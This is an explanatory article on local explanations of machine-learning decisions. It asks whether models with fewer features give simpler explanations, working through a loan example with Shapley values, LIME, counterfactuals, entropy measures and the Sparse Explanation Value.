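# Whether fewer inputs make local explanations simpler, and whether sparse models are easier to interpret

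## What is a local explanation, and how is its complexity measured?

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave one particular output, such as the refusal of one person's loan. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all inputs. Engineers use local explanations to find faults in models, and people affected by a decision use them to understand it, contest it or get a better result next time. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of some automated decisions about them.

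People often propose keeping local explanations simple by building the model on fewer inputs and fewer kinds of data. This assumes that a linear model with few parameters, or a rule set with few rules, is easier to understand than a larger one. Both the proposal and the assumption depend on what "simple" means, and the word can mean several things, as the example of a loan decision shows.

The applicant comes from Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. She is 32, earns 50,000 dollars a year, has 4,000 dollars in her account, and the bank turns her down. To make the arithmetic visible, suppose that she also has 18,000 dollars of debt and that the bank uses the following made-up model, with money in thousands of dollars:

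score = 37 + 0.25 × age + 0.2 × income + 1.0 × balance − 0.5 × debt

The bank lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. She scores 50.

A feature is one input variable that a model uses. This model's features are age, income, balance and debt; in other models, a feature may be a word or a patch of an image. A modality is a kind of data that supplies a group of features. All four features here come from one modality, account records. If the bank also gave the model the applicant's covering letter, text would be a second modality and might add several hundred features, one for each word.

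The bank may well hold thirty fields on each customer. This model gives twenty-six of them a weight of zero, which makes it a sparse model, one in which most possible parameters are zero or absent. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, similarly describe sparsity as a limit on the number of non-zero parameters. They warn against interpreting the remaining coefficients if small changes in the data would select a different set of features.

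### Forms of local explanation

An attribution is a number given to a feature for its contribution to one output. The most widely used attributions are Shapley values, from game theory, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought into a general method called SHAP. To calculate them, we start from the average score, which is what the bank would expect if it knew nothing about the applicant. We then reveal her features one at a time, in some order, and record how much the expected score changes at each step. We repeat this for every possible order, and each feature's Shapley value is the average of the changes it produced. The values always add up to the difference between her score and the average.

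For a linear model with independent features the order makes no difference, and each Shapley value is just the feature's weight times its distance from the average. If the average applicant scores 62, the refusal breaks down like this:

| Feature | Average applicant | This applicant | Attribution in points | Share of total magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance | 12,000 | 4,000 | −8 | 1/2 |
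| Debt | 10,000 | 18,000 | −4 | 1/4 |
| Income | 40,000 | 50,000 | +2 | 1/8 |
| Age | 40 | 32 | −2 | 1/8 |

Order matters when features interact. Suppose the bank deducted another 6 points from anyone with both a low balance and a high debt, and we compared the applicant with a customer who had neither. Whichever feature came second would be assigned the whole deduction, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 3 points. The choice of comparison matters too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that an attribution has meaning only relative to a reference. Compared with a customer who has 20,000 dollars in the account, the applicant's balance lowers her score by 16 points instead of 8, although neither she nor the model has changed.

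A local surrogate is a small model that imitates a large one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The best-known method is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME takes the input apart into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image, and produces thousands of variants with some of the pieces missing. It runs the original model on each variant, gives more weight to variants close to the original input, and fits a simple model to the results. Formally, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimises

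L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, πₓ measures closeness to x, L is the error that g makes in imitating f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest the depth of the tree as the penalty when g is a decision tree, and the number of non-zero weights when g is linear. For text they turn the penalty into a hard limit: it is zero for up to K words and infinite beyond that. An approximate procedure first selects K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. In one image example they set K to 10. They remark that K could be as large as the user can handle, and leave the matter there. So the person who sets K puts a ceiling on the length of a LIME explanation, whether the model underneath uses fifty words or fifty thousand.

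When a model consists of rules, the explanation for a prediction is the rule that applied. Murdoch and colleagues reproduce a list of seven if-then statements, learned from the records of 12,586 patients, that estimates the risk of a stroke within a year. For a patient over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body), the first rule applies and gives a risk of 58.9%. A patient reaches the fifth rule only if the first four do not apply, so a complete explanation for that patient has to include the four unmet conditions.

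Rules can also explain models that contain no rules. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, a method that generates artificial neighbours of the input, fits a decision tree to the original model's outputs on them, and turns the input's path through the tree into a rule. In the paper's example, also a refused loan, the rule is that the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and asks for more than 5,000. LORE also returns changes that would reverse the decision, such as being over 25 and asking for 5,000 or less.

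A counterfactual explanation gives only a change in the inputs that would change the model's output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines it as a statement that certain variables had certain values, and that the model would have returned a different score if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible. For the applicant above, that is an account balance of 14,000 dollars, which would bring her to exactly 60 points. Other counterfactuals are saving 5,000 dollars and paying off 10,000 of debt, or waiting until she is 72. Wachter and colleagues argue that a range of counterfactuals may serve people better than the closest one alone, partly because some variables are easier to change than others.

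A rule is a stronger claim than a counterfactual. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) explains that a counterfactual needs only one case in which the decision flips, while a rule must hold for every case it covers, which makes rules much harder to find. In the loan model, "aged 35 or under, earning at most 50,000, with at most 4,000 in the account" is a valid rule for refusal, because even an applicant with no debt would score at most 59.75 points. The applicant's age, income and balance are therefore a sufficient reason, meaning a set of feature values that fixes the model's output whatever the other features are. Debt is not part of this reason, although it has the second-largest attribution. The same refusal by the same model thus has an attribution over four features, a sufficient reason with three and a counterfactual with one.

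### Three things called complexity

Writers on interpretability use "complexity" to mean the size of the model, the size of the explanation, or the effort a person needs to use it. One of these can be high while another is low.

Model size is a count over the whole model, so it is the same for every input. The loan model has four non-zero weights. Ribeiro and colleagues report explaining forests of 1,000 decision trees, each with its own branches.

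The size of an explanation counts only what the person is shown. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 yes-or-no tests, but any one applicant passes through only ten of them. Zachary Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from root to leaf. Two methods can also explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Because an output can have more than one explanation, it makes little sense to give the size of its explanation without naming the method that produced it.

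Human effort is the time, attention and thought that a person spends on an explanation. It depends partly on the person's expertise. Ribeiro and colleagues suppose that a machine-learning practitioner may manage a small Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which), while a layperson may prefer a few weighted features. Effort also depends on which concepts are familiar. A loan officer may treat "over-indebted" as one item even though its definition has three conditions. Psychologists call a group of items treated as one a cognitive chunk.

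A very short explanation can also leave the reader to guess when it applies. Günther and colleagues point out that an applicant who hears only "raise your balance to 14,000" will assume that saving more than that will not hurt, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. Both assumptions are true in the linear model above, but either can fail in a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), and she cannot tell from the one-line counterfactual whether they hold. They propose a longer text, an "explanation card", that states the range within which the advice stays valid.

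Effort is hard to measure because doing so requires studies with people. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) covers more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods and finds that only one in five evaluated them with users. Most work instead relies on a proxy, an easily computed quantity that stands in for effort. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tries the number of operations needed to work out the output for a given input, which is closer to the task than most proxies. That number depends on the input for a decision tree, but not for a logistic regression or a neural network.

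### Counting size

The usual proxies are size measures, counts taken from a model or from an explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, collects many of them. Sorted by what they count, the common ones are:

| Type of model or explanation | Size of the whole model | Size of the explanation of one output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | Non-zero coefficients | Features with a non-zero contribution |
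| Decision tree | Depth, nodes or leaves | Conditions on the path taken |
| Rule set | Rules, or conditions per rule | Conditions in the rule that fired |
| Attribution, for any model | None | Features above a threshold, or entropy |
| Counterfactual, for any model | None | Features or conditions changed |

Counting the features in an attribution requires a cut-off, because many methods give almost every feature some small non-zero number. The count depends on the cut-off chosen. In the loan case, all four features have at least 10% of the total magnitude, but only two have at least 20%. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, includes a threshold count of this kind. It also uses "effective complexity", the smallest number of top-ranked features needed to influence the output, divided by the number of features available.

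Measuring complexity also requires choosing what to count as one feature, which matters most when a model uses several modalities. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for such models, notes that the complexity of explanations adds up across modalities. *DocXEval* first sums the attributions within groups of features. A 300-word covering letter would add 300 features to an explanation of the bank's model if each word were counted separately, but could add only one if the words were grouped.

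### The entropy measure

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, avoid the cut-off by asking how evenly the attribution spreads over the features. Write φᵢ for the attribution of feature i, and d for the number of features. Each feature's share of the total magnitude is

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / (|φ₁| + … + |φ_d|)

and the complexity of the explanation is the entropy of those shares:

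C = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d)

A feature with a share of zero adds nothing to C. If one feature has all the attribution, C is 0, the simplest case. If all d features have equal shares, C reaches its maximum, ln d. The applicant's shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give C = 1.21, against a maximum of ln 4 = 1.39. This entropy is equivalent to that of about 3.4 equally important features.

The formula uses absolute values, so C does not depend on whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant. Multiplying every attribution by ten does not change C either. C does depend on the reference. If the reference is the customer with 20,000 dollars in the account, and the other averages are unchanged, the balance accounts for two thirds of the total and C falls to 0.98.

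Bhatt and colleagues also show that combining explanations can produce a more complex one. For example, if two methods explain the output of a two-feature model with the attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1), each explanation has an entropy of 0. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest entropy possible for two features.

The maximum is ln d, so it increases with the number of features. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, computed the measure on 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 features, so the maximum ranged from 1.39 to 7.48. *DocXEval* divides the measure by its maximum to put every explanation on a scale from 0 to 1. The loan explanation scores 0.875 on that scale.

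### Simulatability and faithfulness

Simulatability, one goal for an explanation or a model, is how well a person can work out what the model will output for a given input. Lipton's strict version requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time, which anyone can do by hand for the loan model. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective.

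Researchers have used the term "simulatability" in two ways. Some test it with people. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured whether explanations helped users predict a model's behaviour. Others limit a model's size to make it simulatable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines a simulatable model as one whose output a human can calculate after inspecting the whole model, and then caps the depth of decision trees to secure this property. Because depth is a measure of size, treating the cap as simulatability assumes the link between size and understanding that is in question.

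Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. A fluent explanation may be unfaithful because it describes a computation the model did not perform. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether the explanation seems coherent and understandable to people) and utility (whether it helps them reach a goal).

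Bhatt and colleagues measure how faithful an attribution is by changing the inputs. They choose a set of features, replace their values with baseline values, and record how much the output changes. They repeat this for many sets of the same size, then correlate the changes with the sums of the attributions for those sets. For the full loan attribution, the correlation is perfect when the baseline is the average applicant. For instance, the attribution is that balance lowers the score by 8 points and debt lowers it by 4, and resetting both to their averages raises the score by exactly 12.

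If we keep only the largest item in the explanation, we tell the applicant only that her low balance lowered her score by 8 points. The entropy drops from 1.21 to 0, its minimum. The faithfulness correlation, taken over single features, drops from 1 to 0.80 because the shortened explanation assigns zero to three features that affect the score.

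## Why are small models assumed to be easier to understand?

Size measures are useful only if people understand small models better than large ones. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, call this a general assumption in the literature. They extend it to explanations, treating those with more features as less comprehensible than concise ones. This is a separate claim, because a large model can have a short explanation. Ramon and colleagues call the number of features a "convenient proxy" for complexity and accept that other measures exist.

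In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) call the same belief about rule sets conventional wisdom, and then dispute it. Murdoch and colleagues are more cautious, writing that sparse models "can be easier to understand" if only a few signals drive the outcome. Their example is genomics, where a dataset may have millions of features and a sparsity penalty leaves a list short enough for biologists to discuss.

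In *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, Ustun and Rudin (2014) base a measurement on this assumption. They compare ten methods on eight datasets and report a "model size" for each. To reflect interpretability, they define model size as the number of coefficients in a linear model, leaves in a decision tree, or rules in a rule set.

Four arguments support the assumption. People can hold only a few items in mind, a small model takes fewer steps to work through by hand, Occam's razor favours simple hypotheses, and size can be expressed as a count, which an algorithm can minimise.

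### Limits of working memory

Ramon and colleagues, like Ustun and Rudin, appeal to a limit of about seven items. The limit comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which reviews experiments where people heard a list once and repeated it. They could repeat about seven decimal digits. A word drawn from a list of 1,000 carries three times as much information as a digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people should have recalled only two or three such words, but they recalled about five. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of chunks, or familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each one contains.

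Practice can make the chunks larger. Miller describes how Sidney Smith learned to translate each group of three binary digits into one digit from 0 to 7, which turns 18 digits into six. After drilling with this and longer groupings, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits.

The number of variables in a model therefore does not tell us how many items a reader has to hold in mind. Ustun and Rudin's scorecard for diagnosing sleep apnea is a good test case:

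| Patient | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Aged 60 or over | 18 |
| Body mass index of 25 or over | 10 |
| Body mass index of 40 or over | 10 more |
| Snoring | 8 |
| Hypertension | 6 |
| Bronchitis | 4 |
| Cataplexy (sudden muscle weakness) | 2 |
| Dozes off while watching TV | 2 |
| Retired | 2 |
| Female | −8 |

The model predicts sleep apnea if the total exceeds 19. The card has ten rows, which is more than seven, but two of them concern body mass index, which combines height and weight into one number that doctors treat as a unit. The number of chunks on the card depends on who reads it. Miller admits that psychologists are "not very definite" about what counts as a chunk, and notes that five remembered words could also be counted as fifteen speech sounds.

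The memory experiments also tested a different task. People had to repeat a list they could no longer see, whereas a doctor can keep the scorecard on the desk. The memory limit matters more for a customer who hears the reasons for a refusal over the phone.

Cowan later put the limit lower, at about four chunks. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* notes that this estimate applies when experimenters minimise help from long-term memory and grouping. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan kept people from silently rehearsing what they had heard. The participants recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair.

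Memory span also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of about eight for digits, four to five for colours, and one to two for shaded cubes. A designer can't use any of these numbers as a maximum for the number of features in a model. Miller warned against treating every seven in psychology as the same limit, and he ended his own paper suspecting that the number's recurrence was a coincidence.

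### Fewer steps to work through by hand

For example, a 45-year-old woman with a body mass index of 27 who snores and has hypertension would score 10 + 8 + 6 − 8 = 16, so the model predicts that she does not have sleep apnea. A doctor can check this in seconds. Ustun and Rudin also trained a ridge regression, a linear model that keeps nearly every feature, on the same patients. It has 110 coefficients, and few doctors would work through them at a bedside.

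An advantage of this argument is that it is about a specific task, applying a model to new cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues define comprehensibility by the same task, so that one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it. Researchers can test directly whether smaller models are more comprehensible in this sense by giving people models of different sizes and counting their mistakes.

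Even so, size is a rough guide to the work involved. Someone who uses a decision tree follows one path and ignores the other branches, as we saw with the tree of 1,024 leaves. Two models of equal size can also take different amounts of effort to use. Ustun and Rudin's Lasso model for the sleep apnea data had ten coefficients, as the scorecard did, but the Lasso coefficients were decimals. The doctors they worked with found the scorecard's whole numbers easier, partly because they could check predictions for hypothetical patients without a calculator.

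A person can also do the arithmetic correctly and still misunderstand the model. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models*, give an example that predicts a child's age from height and weight, all on standardised scales:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

This model has only two coefficients, but the negative one for weight looks wrong because heavier children tend to be older. The minus sign arises because height and weight are highly correlated (0.9). It means that among children of the same height, the model predicts a lower age for the heavier ones. Even with a model this small, a reader could wrongly conclude that children lose weight as they grow up.

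Bertsimas and colleagues also show that the shortest way to build up a model can be a poor way to explain it. They treat an explanation as a sequence of models, starting from zero, in which each step changes one coefficient. The shortest possible sequence has exactly as many steps as the model has non-zero coefficients, so sparsity is the length of the shortest explanation of this kind. For the model above there are two such sequences, one for each order of the coefficients, and a third sequence takes an extra step:

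| Sequence | Error after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height, then weight | 1.13 | 0.25 | – |
| Weight, then height | 4.74 | 0.25 | – |
| Height at 1.70, then weight, then height at 2.12 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The errors are mean squared errors, and predicting with no features gives an error of 2.04. A reader who starts with weight therefore has, halfway through, a model with a higher error than one that uses no features. The three-step sequence starts with a much better approximation than the other two, but counting steps ranks it last because it is the longest.

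A model can also be easy to apply but implausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues imagine a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones. It can be applied in one step, but people with even a basic knowledge of weather would reject it.

### Occam's razor and description length

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts. In machine learning, people use it mainly to avoid overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data and then does badly on new data.

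The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from the late 1970s, makes the advice precise. The description length of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints them. In an example from *Model Selection Based on MDL* (2000), a one-line program can print "0001" 2,500 times, while a sequence of coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as itself. To choose between hypotheses, we pick the hypothesis h that minimises

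L(h) + L(D | h)

where L(h) is the number of bits needed to describe h, and L(D | h) is the number needed to describe the data D once we know h. Patterson (2001), in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, applies this to decision trees. The first term is then the size of the tree, and the second is the cost of listing the examples that it gets wrong.

Suppose a small tree takes 40 bits to describe and gets 3% of examples wrong, while a large tree takes 200 bits and gets 1% wrong. With 100 examples, it takes about 7 bits to identify each error. The small tree then needs 40 + 3 × 7 = 61 bits in total and the large one needs 207, so the small tree is preferred. With 1,000 examples, each error takes about 10 bits, the totals are 340 and 300 bits, and the large tree is preferred. The preference changes with the number of examples, even though both trees are exactly as easy to read as before.

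Learning theory offers a related defence of the razor. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) explains that a simple rule that works well on the training data will very probably work well on new data too. The usual proof counts the possible rules. About a million rules can fit in 20 bits. A rule that is wrong more than 10% of the time has a chance of less than 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion, of getting 200 random examples all right. The chance that any of the million rules is that bad and still gets all 200 right is therefore below 1 in 1,000.

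The proof depends on the number of rules, and their length matters only because there are few short ones. A list of a million rules, each a thousand pages long, would have the same guarantee as a list of a million short rules, as long as we wrote both lists before seeing the data. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* likewise concludes that learning algorithms of this type do not justify Occam's razor.

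In machine learning, Occam's razor can refer to two claims. One is that simpler models predict new data more accurately, which does not show that people understand them better. The other is that simplicity is valuable for its own sake because people understand simpler models better. This second claim assumes the point in question, so it cannot be evidence for it. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that learning algorithms need a bias towards simplicity to avoid overfitting, but deny that this makes short rules more interpretable.

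A short description can also be hard to follow. A few lines of code can generate digits that look random, but a person who reads the code cannot predict the next digit without working through the calculation.

### A number that an algorithm can minimise

Ustun and Rudin's method chooses coefficients that minimise

error rate + C × number of non-zero coefficients

Here C is the penalty for each coefficient. If C is 0.01, the algorithm adds a coefficient only when it lowers the error rate on the training data by more than one percentage point. Ustun and Rudin call the second term an interpretability penalty. Replacing it with a measure of human understanding would require testing people on every candidate model, and there may be millions.

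This is a good reason to use a count, but it is not evidence that a lower count makes a model easier to understand. Many algorithms do not minimise the count directly. The Lasso, for example, penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead, because that is easier to compute with. Ustun and Rudin point out that it is guaranteed to find the sparsest solution only under restrictive conditions.

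The unit of size also differs between types of model. In the sleep apnea study, the scorecards had 10 coefficients, the trees from one method had a median of 12 leaves, and the rule sets from another had a median of 27 rules. We can't tell from these counts whether ten coefficients are easier to understand than twelve leaves.

Someone can even lower a count without simplifying anything. The loan model from the previous section has four coefficients. If the bank defines "lending strength" as the weighted sum of the four features, the model becomes

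score = 37 + lending strength

The model now has one coefficient and gives each applicant the same score as before. An applicant who hears that her lending strength is too low learns less than she would have from the original four features.

To make models easier to understand, Ustun and Rudin's method keeps them small and also lets users restrict coefficients to whole numbers and fix their signs, so that a known risk factor cannot lower a patient's score.

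### Early objections and current practice

Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Pazzani's objection from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that affects comprehensibility. Pazzani complained that researchers had adopted the assumption without testing it, so it may still be true.

In the position paper *Comprehensible classification models*, Freitas lists several drawbacks of using model size as the only measure of comprehensibility. One is that a very sparse model may seem to oversimplify a complicated problem, a point Ustun and Rudin repeat. Bertsimas and colleagues similarly note that practitioners sometimes prefer deeper decision trees because they can justify those trees more convincingly. Ramon and colleagues cite Freitas's paper as a source for the assumption that smaller models are easier to understand, although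 the paper is also one of the better-known criticisms of that assumption.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton objected to ranking linear models, rules and trees above neural networks for interpretability, as many researchers do. He argued that a linear model with enough features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with two inputs and three hidden units has 13 parameters, while a linear model of text may have a coefficient for each of 10,000 words. This argument challenges the ranking of model types but still assumes that smaller models are easier to understand. Lipton also observed that linear models often depend on heavily engineered features, and a reader may be able to add them up without knowing what they mean.

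Evaluation methods still rely on the assumption that small models are easier to understand. Two examples from 2026 are the effective complexity score in *DocXEval* and the cap on tree depth in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*.

Miller's limit of seven plus or minus two is still in use. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue that someone who reads a table row of 500 columns one value at a time soon exceeds it. They propose grouping related features into a single concept that the reader can recognise as a unit. If that works, an explanation can become easier to understand without using fewer features.

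## Does using fewer features make local explanations simpler?

If a bank cuts its model from thirty features to three, no explanation of its decisions needs to mention more than three. An attribution will have at most three non-zero numbers, a counterfactual will change at most three values, and a sufficient reason will contain at most three features. These limits hold for every applicant, however the model combines its inputs, so this part of the case for using fewer features is sound.

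Using fewer features also lowers the maximum entropy, which is ln d for d features. Going from thirty features to three lowers it from 3.40 to 1.10. But halving the number of features, whether from 1,000 to 500 or from four to two, lowers it by only 0.69.

These limits can fail if the model ignores a feature that is still in the data. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods that explain a model by simulating the removal of features. Some methods replace a removed feature with a neutral value. Others average over its likely values given the remaining features. Covert and colleagues argue that only this kind of averaging is consistent with the axioms of probability. Suppose a model uses only income, but postcode predicts income perfectly. With this averaging, revealing the postcode changes the expected score as much as revealing the income would, so each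 gets half of the credit. The bank can be sure of keeping postcode out of the explanation only if it removes postcode from the data.

A lower maximum also doesn't guarantee a simpler explanation, because the explanation may have been far below the maximum already.

### Eight features against three

Suppose two lenders assess the same applicant, and each approves anyone who scores above 0. Both use additive models, so each feature's contribution does not depend on the other features. We measure contributions relative to a reference applicant, a typical person whom the lender refuses.

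| | Eight-feature model | Three-feature model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference applicant's score | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Contributions | 1.6, and seven of 0.05 | Three of 0.5 |
| This applicant's score | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Features with a non-zero attribution | 8 | 3 |
| Maximum entropy | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Actual entropy | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Features needed to get from the reference to approval | 1 | 3 |

In the eight-feature model, the contributions add up to 1.95. The largest has a share of 1.6 / 1.95 = 0.8205 and each of the others has 0.0256, so the entropy is

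−0.8205 × ln 0.8205 − 7 × 0.0256 × ln 0.0256 = 0.82

In the three-feature model, all the shares are equal, so the entropy is at its maximum. On *DocXEval*'s scale from 0 to 1, the eight-feature model scores 0.39 and the three-feature model scores 1.

The three-feature model has the simpler explanation if we count features, but the more complex one by the other two measures. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cautions that entropy, though convenient to compute, may not match how people think about complexity. The last row is easier to interpret. The lender with eight features can tell the applicant that one thing, say a large deposit, was enough to get her approved, while the lender with three features has to name all three.

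Removing features from a single model can lower or raise the entropy of an explanation, depending on which features are removed. If the lender with the eight-feature model drops the seven features with small contributions and nothing else changes, the entropy falls to 0. If the lender drops only the deposit, seven equal contributions remain and the entropy rises to ln 7, or 1.95. In practice the lender would retrain the model, and the other contributions would change too. To guarantee that no applicant's explanation has an entropy above 0.82, the lender would have to cut the model to two features.

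### The Sparse Explanation Value

The last row of the table is an example of the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), a measure of how simple a single decision is. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose it in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, arguing that people care about the factors behind the decision made about them, not the size of the whole model.

The calculation starts from a reference that gets the opposite outcome to the applicant. Sun and colleagues build it from the average of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical one. Each feature can take either the reference's value or the applicant's, so p features allow 2ᵖ combinations. We can picture these combinations as the corners of a cube (a hypercube if there are more than three features), with an edge between any two corners that differ in one feature. The reference and the applicant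 are at opposite corners.

The cube for the three-feature model has eight corners:

| Features set to the applicant's values | Number of corners | Score | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the reference) | 1 | −1.2 | Refused |
| Any one | 3 | −0.7 | Refused |
| Any two | 3 | −0.2 | Refused |
| All three (the applicant) | 1 | 0.3 | Approved |

A search from the reference gives SEV⁺, the smallest number of features that must change to the applicant's values for the reference to get the applicant's outcome. A search from the applicant gives SEV⁻, the smallest number that must change to the reference's values for the applicant to lose that outcome. Both searches run the model itself at each corner, so their results are exact.

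For the three-feature model, SEV⁺ is 3, but SEV⁻ is 1 because the applicant loses the loan if any one feature returns to its reference value. For the eight-feature model, both values are 1 because the deposit alone raises the reference score from −1 to 0.6, and without it the applicant's score falls from 0.95 to −0.65. The eight-feature model therefore has a shorter explanation of what was enough to get her approved, but under either model it takes only one feature to explain what would have lost her the loan.

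SEV⁻ can also be larger than SEV⁺. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model rates a borrower as high-risk. The borrower rents, has a high-school education and wants a loan of more than 10,000, while the reference has a mortgage, a bachelor's degree and a smaller loan. Changing only the reference's loan to the larger amount would make the reference high-risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. Changing only the borrower's loan to the smaller amount would not make the borrower low-risk. Two features must change, so SEV⁻ is 2.

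Moving the approval threshold can lower one value and raise the other. If the three-feature lender adds 0.8 to everyone's score, the reference scores −0.4. Changing any one feature from the reference value to the applicant's is then enough for approval, and all three must return to their reference values before the applicant loses approval. SEV⁺ drops from 3 to 1 and SEV⁻ rises from 1 to 3, although the features and their contributions are the same.

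An SEV⁺ of 1 is also a weaker claim than a sufficient reason with one feature. It means the deposit is enough when the other seven features have their reference values. If each of those seven could lower the score by 0.1, an applicant with the same deposit could score as low as −1 + 1.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the lender would refuse.

Sun and colleagues computed both values on six datasets for two logistic regressions, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. One of the regressions used the Lasso and the other was a ridge regression. These are the average results for the ridge regression, which keeps nearly every feature:

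| Dataset and prediction | Features | SEV⁺ | SEV⁻ | SEV⁻ after training for it | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 7 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 68% | 65% |
| Adult, high income | 14 | 2.27 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 85% | 84% |
| MIMIC-III, death in hospital | 14 | 4.27 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 89% | 89% |
| German Credit, default | 20 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.04 | 73% | 75% |
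| FICO, late payment | 23 | 1.28 | 2.76 | 1.14 | 71% | 68% |
| Diabetes, return to hospital | 33 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 62% | 56% |

Most of the values are low even though these models are not sparse. They also don't rise with the number of features, since SEV⁺ is 1.00 for the dataset with 33 features and 4.27 for one with 14. Exceptions to the low values include the boosted trees' average SEV⁺ of 5.26 on MIMIC-III and average SEV⁻ of 3.58 on FICO.

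Comparing models of the same data is fairer. On Adult, the Lasso regression set 88% of its coefficients to zero and had an average SEV⁺ of 1.96, somewhat better than the ridge regression's 2.27. On MIMIC-III, Lasso was slightly worse than ridge, at 4.36 against 4.27. The linear models with the lowest SEV⁺ on Adult, which Sun and colleagues had trained specifically to have short explanations, had no zero coefficients.

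They did this with two methods. The first, Vol-Opt, is for linear models. Changing one feature can move the reference's score past the threshold if the applicant's value is far enough from the reference's. The distance needed is the size of the reference's score divided by the size of the coefficient. With a reference score of −1, the distance is 2 units for a coefficient of 0.5 and 1 unit for a coefficient of 1. The region where applicants need two or more features has a volume proportional to the product of these distances, so Vol-Opt trains the model to make the product small. A coefficient near zero makes its distance very large, so Vol-Opt pushes coefficients away from zero, whereas the Lasso pushes them towards it.

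All-Opt also works for neural networks and boosted trees. During training, it tries every one-feature change on every positive case and adds a penalty if none changes the outcome. Accuracy fell by three points on COMPAS and FICO and by six on Diabetes. Sun and colleagues describe the loss as negligible, which is fair for three other datasets in the table but not for these.

They also tried barring some features from the explanation while leaving them in the model, since nobody can act on advice to change their age. When explanations couldn't use sex or age, 34% of the COMPAS cases had no explanation, because no change to the other five features would reverse the prediction. After retraining with All-Opt, this fell to 3%.

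SEV depends heavily on the reference. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, point out that it tends to be small when the reference is far away. In their example, a 21-year-old with a 3-year credit history is told that 15 years of history would change the decision. This explanation changes only one feature, but it is unrealistic because the person would have needed credit at age six. They propose choosing the nearest of several references, or letting a reference shift slightly. For one person in the FICO data, the explanation changed three features with a single average reference, three with the nearest of several, and two with a reference that could shift.

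For decision trees, *Improving Decision Sparsity* treats every leaf with the opposite outcome as a possible reference. If an applicant's leaf branches off from the same test as another leaf, changing one feature is always enough to reverse the decision, provided that no test in the tree leads to two leaves with the same outcome. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, every leaf is paired with another in this way. A tree can therefore be arbitrarily large and still have a one-feature explanation for every decision.

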